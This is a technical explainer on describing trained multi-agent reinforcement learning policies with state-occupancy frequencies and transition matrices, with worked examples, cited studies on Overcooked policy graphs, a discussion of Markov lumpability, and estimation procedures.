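# Describing what trained multi-agent policies do with state-occupancy frequencies and transition probabilities

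## What reward curves leave out

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs (the agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment, adjusting their behaviour to collect more numerical reward. Researchers usually follow the agents' progress on a plot of reward against training time, which shows how much reward the agents collect but not what they do to collect it. Two statistics help describe that behaviour. State occupancy is the share of time the agents spend in each of a set of situations, and the transition matrix lists how often each situation leads to each of the others.

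### Markov games and returns

The standard model of a multi-agent environment is the Markov game. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953 as a "stochastic game", and Littman (1994) proposed it as a basis for learning in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had mostly used a model with a single learner, which could represent other agents only as fixed parts of the environment.

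A Markov game has a set of agents, a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. Play starts in a state drawn from an initial distribution $\mu$. At each time step, every agent observes the state $s$ and picks an action, and these actions form the joint action $a$. The environment then moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, and each agent receives its own reward. The Markov property means that earlier events don't affect these probabilities once the current state and joint action are known.

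*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a foraging game on a grid as an example. The state records the position of every agent and item, and which items the agents have collected. An agent can move, try to collect an item or do nothing. Some items require two agents to act together.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each of its actions, and the joint policy $\pi$ is the set of all the agents' policies. The return is the reward that an agent or team collects over an episode, one run of the game from start to finish. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Because both the environment and the policies can be random, algorithms aim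 to maximize the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode could go.

### What a reward curve records

A reward curve, or learning curve, plots average return against training time. To draw one, an experimenter tests the current policy at regular intervals during training. In a single-agent example from Albrecht and colleagues, each point is the average return over 100 test episodes from each of 100 training runs. The runs differ only in their seed, the number that initializes the random number generator. A shaded band shows how much the runs vary.

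The reward curve is a good check on whether learning works when all agents share one reward, but it is less helpful when one agent's gain is the other's loss. In their textbook, Albrecht and colleagues plot curves for two such agents trained together. Each agent has improved enough to beat an untrained opponent, but neither outperforms the other, so the curves don't show that either has learned anything. They recommend testing against a fixed opponent in such games and, more generally, plotting other measures alongside the return, such as win rates or episode lengths.

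Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) needed such extra measures in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 per step while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters. Later the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away. The seekers then learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, and the hiders began to lock all the boxes first.

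To track these phases, the researchers measured how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents had locked. Reward did not reliably show when agents had learned new skills. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against box riding, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

### Occupancy, transitions and the return

Comparing performance on a task is the de facto way to compare policies, according to *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020), though some earlier researchers had compared the places that policies visit or the transitions between discrete states. Occupancy and transition probabilities have precise definitions in a Markov game. The discounted state occupancy of a joint policy is

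$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

Here $\Pr(s_t = s)$ is the probability that the game is in state $s$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes $d(s)$ sum to 1 over all states. Without discounting, $d(s)$ is the share of time steps spent in $s$.

The transition matrix has one row and one column for each state. If the agents' policies depend only on the current state, its entries are

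$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a).$$

Each entry in the transition matrix is the probability that $s'$ comes next when the current state is $s$, so every row adds up to 1. These probabilities depend on both the agents' choices and the environment, so a transition can be frequent because the agents seek it or because it happens regardless of what they do.

The transition matrix $P$ and the initial distribution $\mu$ together determine the occupancy $d$. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *Convex Markov Games*. With $d$ and $\mu$ as row vectors, it is $d = (1-\gamma)\,\mu\,(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It follows from $\mu P^t$ being the distribution over states after $t$ steps. The occupancy does not determine the transition matrix, since many matrices can produce the same occupancy.

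The return contains less information than either summary. Suppose for simplicity that an agent's reward $r(s)$ depends only on the state. Its expected reward at step $t$ is the sum over states of $\Pr(s_t = s)\,r(s)$. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$, adding up over all steps and collecting the terms for each state gives

$$\text{expected return} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\,r(s).$$

The expected return is therefore a weighted sum of the occupancies, with the rewards as weights. If rewards also depend on actions, the occupancy of each pair of state and joint action replaces $d(s)$. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) states a version for fixed-length episodes and describes it as well known.

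Policies with different state occupancies can have the same average reward. If three states give rewards of 0, 1 and 2, an agent that stays in the state with reward 1 gets the same average reward as one that divides its time equally between the other two. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) uses this fact in planning for a single agent. Its method searches for a set of policies that all get close to the maximum reward but behave differently, and it measures the difference by the distance between their occupancies.

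The sum leaves out the order of events unless the state includes some record of the past. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) lists fairness, imitation, exploration and sensitivity to risk among the objectives that ordinary additive rewards fail to capture. Gemp and colleagues address such cases by letting an agent's goal be a more general function of its occupancy. If that function is a weighted sum, their model reduces to the ordinary Markov game.

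### Two agents and one machine

A small example shows how much behaviour can vary while the return stays the same. Two agents, A and B, share one machine. Whoever holds it earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing. There are two states, "A holds it" and "B holds it". Consider four patterns of use:

- A holds the machine permanently.
- The agents alternate strictly, one step each.
- The agents take long turns: whoever holds the machine keeps it for the next step with probability 0.98.
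- A fair coin decides the holder at each step.

| Pattern | Team reward per step | Long-run share of time A holds it | Probability that A keeps it | Probability that B keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly by A | 1 | 1 | 1 | no data |
| Strict alternation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Long turns | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent always holds the machine, so the team earns the maximum reward of 1 per step under all four patterns. A team reward curve would therefore be at its maximum whichever pattern the agents followed, and further training would not favor any pattern over the others.

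Occupancy distinguishes the monopoly, in which A always holds the machine, from the other three patterns, in which each agent holds it half the time. Those three differ in the last two columns, which give the diagonal of the transition matrix. The difference would matter to an agent whose work spoils if it waits more than ten steps. About 82% of the long turns last more than ten steps, compared with about 0.1% of the turns under the coin and none under strict alternation.

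Separate reward curves for A and B would reveal the monopoly, because A would earn 1 per step and B nothing, but they would not distinguish the other three patterns, in which each agent averages 0.5 per step. Averaging over training runs can hide the monopoly too. If A takes over the machine in half the runs and B in the other half, both average curves settle at 0.5, just as they would under alternation, and only the wide spread between runs would show the difference.

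The occupancies in the table are long-run shares. Discounted occupancy also depends on who starts. If A always starts and $\gamma = 0.9$, A's discounted share is about 0.53 under strict alternation, 0.55 under the coin and 0.87 under long turns. If each agent is equally likely to start, all three shares are 0.5. A difference in discounted occupancy can therefore come from the opening steps rather than from a lasting advantage.

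Trained agents can likewise share rewards equally without taking orderly turns. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) reports experiments with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. Five trained agents scored 0.962 on a measure of how fairly they shared rewards, which would normally suggest near-perfect coordination. Yet the trained agents did worse than agents acting at random on all the main measures of turn-taking, for every number of agents tested.

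### Similar returns in a three-agent task

*Beyond Rewards*, a Google Research paper by Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), gives an early published example of similar returns with different behaviour. The researchers trained three agents on a simple "hill-climbing" task in 50 independent trials of 100,000 steps each. The agents start at the centre of a flat area, equally far from three hills, and each earns reward by moving to any of them. An episode lasts 50 steps.

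Two hand-picked trials, A and B, ended with similar returns, but the trained agents took quite different paths. Agent 1 behaved the same way in both trials, while agents 0 and 2 did not. There are 27 ways to assign three agents to three hills, and no obvious reason to prefer one. The two trials show that similar returns can come from different behavior, but not how often this happens, and a task with three equivalent goals makes it likely.

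These differences matter when agents meet new partners. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a game in which agents from one training run have learned to always pick green, while an agent from another run has learned to always pick purple. Each convention works within its own run, but agents from different runs fail to coordinate.

Omidshafiei and colleagues identified behaviours by training a neural network on trajectories, the records of states and actions in each episode, rather than by counting visits to states. One part of the network compresses a trajectory into a short list of numbers for the whole group and another for each agent. A second part is trained to reproduce each agent's actions from that agent's numbers and the current state. Training also keeps each agent's numbers close to values predicted from the group's numbers, which ties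 individual behaviour to joint behaviour. Trajectories with similar numbers form clusters, and the researchers looked at the paths in a cluster to see what the agents were doing. In one cluster from the hill-climbing task, all three agents went to the top-left hill. In another, agents 0 and 2 went to the bottom-left hill and agent 1 went to the right.

The *Appendix for 'Beyond Rewards'* reports that trajectories with low, medium and high returns formed recognisable clusters, even though the method uses no information about rewards. Behaviour and return are related, but one return can correspond to several behaviours.

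A second task makes this especially clear. Two agents move around an area with two circular regions, 1 and 2. Each receives a reward of 1 per step when both are in region 1 or when one is in each region. Otherwise they receive nothing. Over 50 training runs, the method found three main clusters, matching the three rewarded arrangements. In one run, the agents kept switching between two clusters during training. Results for the individual agents showed that the switching came from one agent, while the other had settled on a consistent behaviour.

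The researchers also tested the method on OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. They mixed 400 trajectories from four stages of training, and the resulting clusters corresponded well to human experts' labels for those stages.

Following behaviour throughout training with this approach requires storing very large sets of trajectories, and the analyst still has to work out what each cluster represents. Occupancy and transition tables need no extra neural network, and they are easier to read because each row refers to a situation the analyst defined beforehand.

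## Choosing the states to count

An analyst first has to decide which situations to treat as states. The full environment state usually has so many possible values that most would occur once or never in the recorded play. Analysts therefore use abstract states, each of which groups many full states. In a kitchen game, the abstract state "the agent is holding an onion" could include thousands of full states that differ in where the agents stand and what is in the pots.

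Occupancy stays correct however the analyst groups states into categories, because a category's share of time is the sum of its states' shares. But a transition matrix between categories can give wrong predictions more than one step ahead if states in the same category lead to different next categories.

### How the number of joint states grows

A full joint state combines the states of all the agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) writes it as a vector $(s^1, \dots, s^K)$ for $K$ agents, where every entry comes from the same set $\mathcal{S}$. There are $|\mathcal{S}|^K$ such vectors, and a transition matrix over them has $|\mathcal{S}|^{2K}$ entries. For agents on a grid of 25 cells, where several agents can share a cell, the numbers are:

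| Agents | Joint states | Entries in the transition matrix | Joint states if identities don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 625 | 25 |
| 2 | 625 | 390,625 | 325 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 244 million | 2,925 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 153 billion | 20,475 |
| 5 | 9.8 million | 95 trillion | 118,755 |

Full joint states preserve every coordination pattern in the agents' positions, but four agents have more joint states than a recording of 100,000 steps could cover, even if no state repeated. Counting full joint states therefore suits small environments with two or three agents.

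Ignoring identities, as in the last column, helps when the agents are interchangeable and the analyst only cares how many are in each place. It would be a mistake in the example of two agents sharing a machine, because "A holds it" and "B holds it" would become a single state and a monopoly would look the same as alternation.

In the model from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. If each agent also chooses its action based only on its own state, $K$ separate matrices describe the joint process completely. For five agents on the grid, these matrices have 3,125 entries in total, compared with 95 trillion for the joint matrix. But agents that respond to one another don't meet this condition, and their responses are often what the analyst wants to study.

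### Smaller sets of states

The simplest reduction is to record only one agent's position. This gives marginal occupancy, which needs little data and is easy to draw as a map but contains no information about coordination. Suppose two agents each spend half their time in each of two rooms. They could be together all the time or never, and their separate maps would look the same. Recording both positions gives four joint states, whose frequencies distinguish the two cases. A yes/no feature for whether the agents share a room would also distinguish them.

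An analyst can also follow separate components of the environment, such as doors, cooking pots or movable boxes. Studies of cyber defence often track each host computer on a network this way. Ten components with three values each need ten transition tables of nine entries, whereas a joint table would have 59,049 rows. Separate tables work well for components that have little effect on each other, but they can't show, for example, that two hosts always fail together.

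Predicates are statements about the state that are either true or false, such as "a pedestrian is ahead", though researchers also use the word for features with a few possible values. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) described a vehicle's situation with eleven predicates. They used thresholds to classify its speed as "stopped", "slow", "medium" or "high", and other predicates recorded features such as nearby crosswalks and cyclists. The predicates' values can be combined into 122,880 possible states, but the 830 driving scenes contain only about 33,000 frames. They tried several sets of predicates before choosing this one, which did well on their measures of explanation quality and kept the number of states manageable.

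Predicates are easy to read, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people write them by hand for each environment. They are also limited to what the data contain. The driving data did not include the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues could only record whether a light was present, and approaching a red light could count as the same state as approaching a green one.

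In repeated games, the natural state is often the last joint action. Two players who can each cooperate or defect have four possible joint actions, and $n$ players with $m$ actions each have $m^n$. If the actions are prices on a grid, a finer grid means more states. This choice of state is mathematically convenient because, when every player's policy depends only on the last joint action, the sequence of joint actions is exactly Markov.

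The actions of a single agent can also serve as states. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) treats each type of tool call made by language-model agents as a state and pools the transitions from ten simulated worlds. It includes only states with at least 20 visits.

Episode outcomes are coarser still. In the hill-climbing task of Omidshafiei and colleagues, for example, an analyst could label each episode by the hill each agent reached. Outcomes are useful for questions about who wins or who gets what, but they leave out everything that happens along the way. Transitions between outcomes are rarely useful for frozen policies (those with learning switched off). If every episode starts afresh, the last outcome has no influence on the next, so every row of the transition matrix repeats the overall outcome frequencies.

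Finally, an algorithm can choose the categories. *AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) lets users group states by k-means, a method that divides data points into $k$ clusters around $k$ centres. The user picks $k$, so the transition matrix has at most $k$ rows. Matrices with ten clusters showed an agent moving randomly early in training and making more selective transitions late in training. In a user study, 12 of 13 data scientists interpreted such a matrix correctly. CAPS (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) groups states with a decision tree instead and adds descriptions in ordinary language.

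Learned clusters save work and can reveal distinctions nobody thought to look for. But a cluster's boundary may be an arbitrary threshold, and clusters learned separately for two policies may not match, which makes the policies' transition matrices hard to compare. These clusters group individual moments of play, whereas *Beyond Rewards* clusters whole trajectories.

### Policy graphs in Overcooked

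In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024) used policy graphs to test how much of an agent's behaviour is preserved when a few predicates replace the full state. A policy graph has a node for each abstract state $s$ and an edge for each recorded combination of state, action and next state. Each node stores the probability of its state, which is the occupancy. Each edge stores $P(s', a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the next state is $s'$. Summing the edges from $s$ to $s'$ over all actions gives the transition matrix, so a policy graph contains the occupancies, the transition probabilities and the agent's choices of action.

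The researchers used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, collect it with a dish and deliver it. Both cooks receive 3 points when either puts an onion in a pot or takes a dish, 5 for taking soup and 20 for delivering it. The researchers trained agents on each of five kitchen layouts for a million steps with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

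Ten predicates described each state from one agent's point of view:

- *held* and *held_partner* give the item that the agent and its partner are holding: an onion, a tomato, a dish, soup or nothing.
- *pot_state* records whether a pot is empty, waiting for more onions, cooking or finished.
- Six position predicates cover the onions, tomatoes, dishes, pot, serving area and soup. Each gives the next action on the quickest way to that object: one of four moves, "interact" or "stay".
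- *partner_zone* gives the partner's direction as one of eight compass points.

These predicates allow $5 \times 5 \times 4 \times 6^6 \times 8 = 37{,}324{,}800$ states. To build each graph, the researchers recorded 1,500 episodes of 400 steps, converted every step into predicates and counted what followed each state. The graphs with all ten predicates contained between 900 and 8,566 states, so the agents never reached most of the possible states in these episodes.

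Including actions in the graph can distinguish a useless action from deliberate waiting. In one fragment of a graph, an agent holding a dish faces the onion supply. It moves right with probability 0.8 and tries to pick up an onion with probability 0.2, which has no effect because its hands are full. A transition matrix would show the failed pickup only as a 0.2 probability of staying in the same state.

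The team built two versions of each graph. A greedy graph keeps only the most common action in each state, while a stochastic graph keeps every action with its probability. To test the graphs, they turned each one into a surrogate agent that plays the game by looking up its current state in the graph. The greedy surrogate takes the stored action, and the stochastic surrogate draws an action from the recorded probabilities. If the graph does not contain the current state, the surrogate uses a state that differs in only one predicate, or acts at random if there is none. If the predicates leave out important information, the surrogate should play badly.

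An earlier test with a single agent had gone well. In Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the surrogate succeeded in 78.16% of episodes and the original in 78.65%. In Overcooked, the results over 500 episodes varied by layout:

| Layout | What the agents must do | Original mean score | States in the graph* | Result for the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | Share a cramped room | 387.87 | 475 to 1,734 | Greedy beat the originals; stochastic did not |
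| unident_s | Cook on separate sides, each with everything needed | 757.71 | 202 to 900 | Greedy beat the originals; stochastic did not |
| random1 | Avoid blocking narrow corridors | 266.01 | 2,663 to 8,566 | Greedy failed; stochastic nearly matched the originals |
| random3 | Avoid blocking narrow corridors | 62.50 | 2,195 to 5,436 | Both did better with the partner's position |
| random0 | Pass items over a counter | 395.01 | 1,793 to 4,392 | Good scores required the partner's position |

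*From the graph without predicates about the partner to the graph with all ten.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues concluded that stochastic graphs are more reliable than greedy ones. Greedy graphs can remove noise from a policy, which would explain why some surrogates outperform the original policies, but they can also remove choices that matter. For example, in a corridor, an agent that always makes the same move in the same abstract state may never get out of its partner's way.

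The researchers built four graphs per layout to test whether the states needed to include the partner's item and position. In most layouts, the surrogates worked without either. The exception was random0, where neither cook can make soup alone. There, the greedy surrogate spent 30.6% of its steps in states missing from its graph when the states included the partner's item but not its position, and less than 1% when they included both.

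The surrogate test scores a graph mainly by reward, so it has the same weakness as a reward curve. In Cartpole, the success rates were almost identical, but the correlation between the two agents' average cart movements was only 0.26. A surrogate that earns more reward than the original is also a warning sign, since it must be behaving differently.

Choosing the graph that assigns the highest probability to the recorded play is also risky. The Overcooked graphs with the fewest predicates did best on this measure, because the next state is easier to predict when there are fewer possible states.

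### What intention-aware policy graphs add

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) extended the Overcooked work to a PPO agent that had trained with a partner that learned only by imitating recordings of human players. The table shows the difference between the surrogate's score and the original's for this agent and for a PPO agent that had trained with another PPO agent. Negative numbers mean the surrogate scored lower.

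| Layout and training partner | Original score | No partner predicates | Partner's item | Partner's position | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple, PPO | 387.87 | −19.39 | −15.51 | −7.76 | −3.88 |
| simple, human imitator | 251.26 | −60.96 | −34.66 | −25.26 | −7.36 |
| random0, PPO | 395.01 | −19.75 | −15.80 | −11.85 | −19.75 |
| random0, human imitator | 107.99 | −107.99 | −107.99 | +0.61 | +8.61 |
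| unident_s, PPO | 757.71 | −7.58 | −7.58 | −7.58 | −7.58 |
| unident_s, human imitator | 102.12 | −13.02 | −10.82 | −13.22 | −13.72 |

In random0, the surrogate for the agent paired with the human imitator scored zero when its states left out the partner's position, but matched the original when they included it. The surrogate for the agent paired with a PPO agent lost 5% or less in every version. The right predicates therefore depend on the policy as well as the environment. The partner's position may matter less in the second case because two agents that learn together settle into a routine in which neither has to keep track of the other.

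Intention-aware graphs also connect states to possible goals. The analyst proposes a "desire" $d$, which consists of a set of states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that would achieve the goal there. For serving soup, $S_d$ contains the states in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving area, and $a_d$ is "interact". The intention value $I_d(s)$ is the probability that an agent starting in $s$ will eventually reach $S_d$ and take that action. For a state outside $S_d$, it is the average of the values of the next states:

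$$I_d(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, I_d(s').$$

Inside $S_d$, the probability of taking $a_d$ immediately counts towards the value, and the sum covers only the other actions.

The analyst attributes an intention to the agent only when $I_d(s)$ reaches a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the analyst can explain what the agent is doing more of the time, but more of the explanations turn out wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues could attribute an intention to one PPO agent 77% of the time in the random0 layout, and the expected rate of fulfilment was 91%. In the simple layout, they could attribute an intention to the agents that specialized in delivering soup only about 15% of the time.

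The human imitator and its partner scored 102.12 in unident_s, but checking for goals showed that the imitator did all the work. Its partner never entered a state in which it could add an onion to a pot or deliver soup. The partner's surrogate still came within about 14 points of the original score, so the surrogate test alone would not have revealed this.

In the simple layout, adding both partner predicates reduced entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from 1.46 to 1.31 bits for the next action of the human imitator's partner, but raised it from 0.52 to 0.90 bits for the next state. For an agent acting at random, the entropy of its action stayed close to the maximum of 2.58 bits whichever predicates were used.

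A set of states can give low entropy and still be a poor choice. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. An agent earns reward for going up on green and loses reward for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it chooses at random between the three other directions. Merging yellow with green gives lower entropy over the agent's actions than merging yellow with red. But a surrogate built on that merged state would go up on green only about 9% of the time, even though this is the only decision that earns reward.

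### When merging states destroys the Markov property

Calculating intention values involves multiplying probabilities along paths through the graph, which is valid only if the abstract states have the Markov property, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Merging states can destroy this property even when the full environment has it. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the process over merged states as "possibly non-Markov".

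The problem comes from averaging. Let $i$ and $j$ be two groups of states, and let $d(s)$ be the long-run occupancy of state $s$. The transition probability that an analyst measures from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\hat P(i,j) = \sum_{s \in i} \frac{d(s)}{d(i)} \sum_{s' \in j} P(s,s'),$$

where $d(i)$ is the total occupancy of the group. Each underlying state contributes in proportion to the time the agents spend in it. The average is correct for a randomly chosen visit to the group, but a particular visit may follow a path that makes some of the underlying states much more likely than others.

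John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell gave the condition under which this does not matter, known as lumpability. For any two groups $i$ and $j$, every state in $i$ must have the same total probability of leading to $j$:

$$\sum_{s' \in j} P(u,s') = \sum_{s' \in j} P(v,s') \quad \text{for all } u, v \in i.$$

If the condition holds, the probability of moving to each group doesn't depend on which state in the current group the agents are in, so the merged process is Markov. Since $P$ depends on the joint policy, the same grouping can be lumpable for one set of agents and not for another. An analyst who compares policies should therefore check the condition for each one.

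A cycle of three states shows what goes wrong without lumpability. Suppose three agents take turns with a machine, so that the state always goes from X to Y to Z and back to X. An analyst who is only interested in the first agent merges Y and Z into M, "another agent has the machine". The occupancies are still right: 1/3 for X and 2/3 for M. But Y always leads to another state in M, while Z never does, so the states are not lumpable. Half of the visits to M are to Y and half to Z, which gives the matrix

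$$\hat P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with X first and M second.

The first agent always waits exactly two steps. This matrix gives the correct average wait, but it treats the length of each wait as random, with a quarter of waits lasting more than two steps. It therefore does not show the regular turn-taking.

The same matrix would be exactly right for a different process, in which each of X, Y and Z leads to either of the other two with equal probability. Merging Y and Z does no harm there, because both have the same probability of leading back to X. After the merge, one-step transition frequencies cannot distinguish this irregular process from the strict cycle.

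### The Chapman-Kolmogorov check

Looking two steps ahead does distinguish them. In a Markov chain with a fixed one-step transition matrix $P$, the two-step matrix is $P^2$ and the $n$-step matrix is $P^n$. This follows from the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation, which sums over the intermediate states. To check whether the data fit this pattern, the analyst counts how often each state follows each other state exactly $n$ steps later and compares the result with $\hat P^n$.

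For the cycle, the fitted matrix gives the probability of being in M two steps after being in M as

$$\hat P^2(M,M) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

The two terms are the paths through X and through M. The true value is 0.5, because the state two steps after Y is X and the state two steps after Z is Y. The error is larger at three steps. The first agent always has the machine again three steps after it last had it, but the fitted matrix gives this a probability of 0.25.

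Some difference will appear by chance in any finite recording, so the analyst needs to know how much the estimates vary between episodes. It also makes sense to check several values of $n$, including the longest time over which the analyst wants to predict. Even then, passing the check does not prove the states are Markov, because some processes with longer memory also satisfy the equation.

### Longer memory and the size of the bins

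A more direct test is to check whether the state before the current one helps to predict the next. The analyst splits each row of the matrix according to that earlier state. In the cycle, this removes all the uncertainty, because M always leads to M if the state before it was X and to X if the state before it was M.

A likelihood-ratio test can show whether such a difference is larger than chance would produce. It compares how probable the recorded play is under two models, one that uses the last two states and one that uses only the last. With $m$ states and all transitions possible, the larger model has $m(m-1)^2$ extra parameters. That is 2 extra parameters for two states and 810 for ten, so the test needs a lot of data.

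If the test finds longer memory, the analyst can split the category that causes it or define states as pairs of successive categories. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes notation for transition models that depend on $k$ earlier steps. Sometimes no fixed number of steps is enough. For example, an agent might take a free machine with probability 0.5 if it has held that machine before and 0.2 if it has not. The agent could have last held the machine arbitrarily long ago, but a yes/no predicate for "has held the machine" captures this history. Policies with internal memory can cause the same difficulty even when the analyst records the full environment state.

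The analyst also has to divide continuous quantities such as speed and position into bins. Suppose an agent moves one cell clockwise at every step around a ring of 12 cells. If each cell is a state, the agent never stays in the same state. With bins of three cells, its probability of staying in the same bin is 2/3, and with bins of six cells it is 5/6. Wider bins make the agent appear to linger more, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

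Analysts can test for this by repeating the calculation with bins half and twice as wide, or with different numbers of clusters. Individual probabilities will change, as they do for the ring, so analysts should compare the conclusions instead. For example, if one policy appears to linger more than another, it should do so at every reasonable bin size. A finding that appears at only one setting may be an artefact of where the boundaries fall.

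## Recording play and estimating the two summaries

After choosing the states, the analyst records the trained agents as they play, counts visits and transitions, and converts the counts into shares and probabilities. The results depend on how the analyst records play as well as on the agents, so two analysts can get different numbers from the same policies.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the policies, so that the agents stop learning.
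2. Fix which agents play together and which starting states they play from.
3. Decide whether the agents sample actions from their policies' probabilities or always take the most probable action (greedy play).
4. Record the state at every step, together with the episode, the training seed and the reason the episode ended.
5. Count the visits to each state and the transitions between each pair of states.
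6. Divide the visits by the total number of steps to get the occupancy, and divide each row of transition counts by its sum to get the transition matrix.

Without the first step, the counts would mix the behaviour of many policies. Etesami explains in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) that if players update their policies after every action, the distribution of states keeps changing during data collection. An earlier algorithm, from Qin and Etesami's *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (2023), avoids this problem by having each player keep its policy fixed for a whole episode while it counts visits and transitions.

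Fixed starting states make comparisons fair. In its final test, *TANDEM* (2026) runs every method on the same 100 simulated worlds, none of which appear in training, so a difference between two methods can't come from one of them getting easier worlds.

Analysts should also publish these decisions. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that many left out how often the agents were tested or the number of test runs. Papers reported different scores for the same algorithm on the same StarCraft map, even when the game version, training time and every other reported detail matched.

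### From counts to probabilities

Let $N(s)$ be the number of recorded visits to state $s$, and $M(s,s')$ the number of times $s'$ comes directly after $s$. The estimates are

$$\hat d(s) = \frac{N(s)}{\sum_u N(u)}, \qquad \hat P(s,s') = \frac{M(s,s')}{\sum_u M(s,u)}.$$

The second denominator is the number of departures from $s$, including those that lead back to $s$. It can be smaller than the number of visits because the last state of an episode has no successor. An episode with 100 recorded states therefore has 99 transitions. Within one episode, the numbers of arrivals in a state and departures from it can differ by at most one, so a larger difference indicates a programming error.

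How to treat the last state depends on why the episode ended. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when play reaches a final state, such as checkmate, and the analyst can then count a transition into an extra state called "ended". An episode is truncated when time runs out but play could have continued. The analyst then counts no transition from the last state, because the next state is unknown. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the same distinction to training, where agents still estimate the future value of states they reach at a time limit.

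The analyst should never count a transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next. Suppose B holds the shared machine for the first 50 steps of every 100-step episode and A holds it for the last 50. A never gives up the machine within an episode. Joining the episodes would add a false transition from A to B at each boundary, and A would appear to give up the machine with probability 0.02 per step.

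If the recording contains no departures from a state, there is no data for that state's row of the transition matrix. Etesami's formula replaces the zero denominator with 1, which makes every entry in the row 0, whereas Teodorescu's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2009) sets the probability of staying in the state to 1. Marking the row "no data" is safer, as an example from Teodorescu shows. In it, a simulation of a four-state chain produced the sequence 3, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 1. The table compares the true matrix with the estimate from this sequence. Each cell lists the probabilities of moving to states 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order.

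| Current state | True row | Estimated row |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | all four equal 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| State 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| State 3 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.75 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| State 4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 |

State 1 appears only at the end of the sequence, so its row in the estimate comes entirely from the convention. Under the estimate, play always ends up in state 1 and stays there, but the true long-run share of state 1 is about 10%. The estimate also gives nine transitions zero probability, although every transition is possible.

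### Smoothing

Smoothing removes false zeros by adding a small number $\alpha$ to every transition count before normalising. With $m$ states, the estimate becomes

$$\hat P_\alpha(s,s') = \frac{M(s,s') + \alpha}{\sum_u M(s,u) + m\alpha}.$$

In Bayesian terms, the analyst starts with a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of a row, and updates it with the counts. The formula gives the mean of the updated distribution. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, used this method to estimate how countries move between 21 levels of democracy and autocracy. Klimm set $\alpha = 1/21$, which adds the equivalent of one departure to each row.

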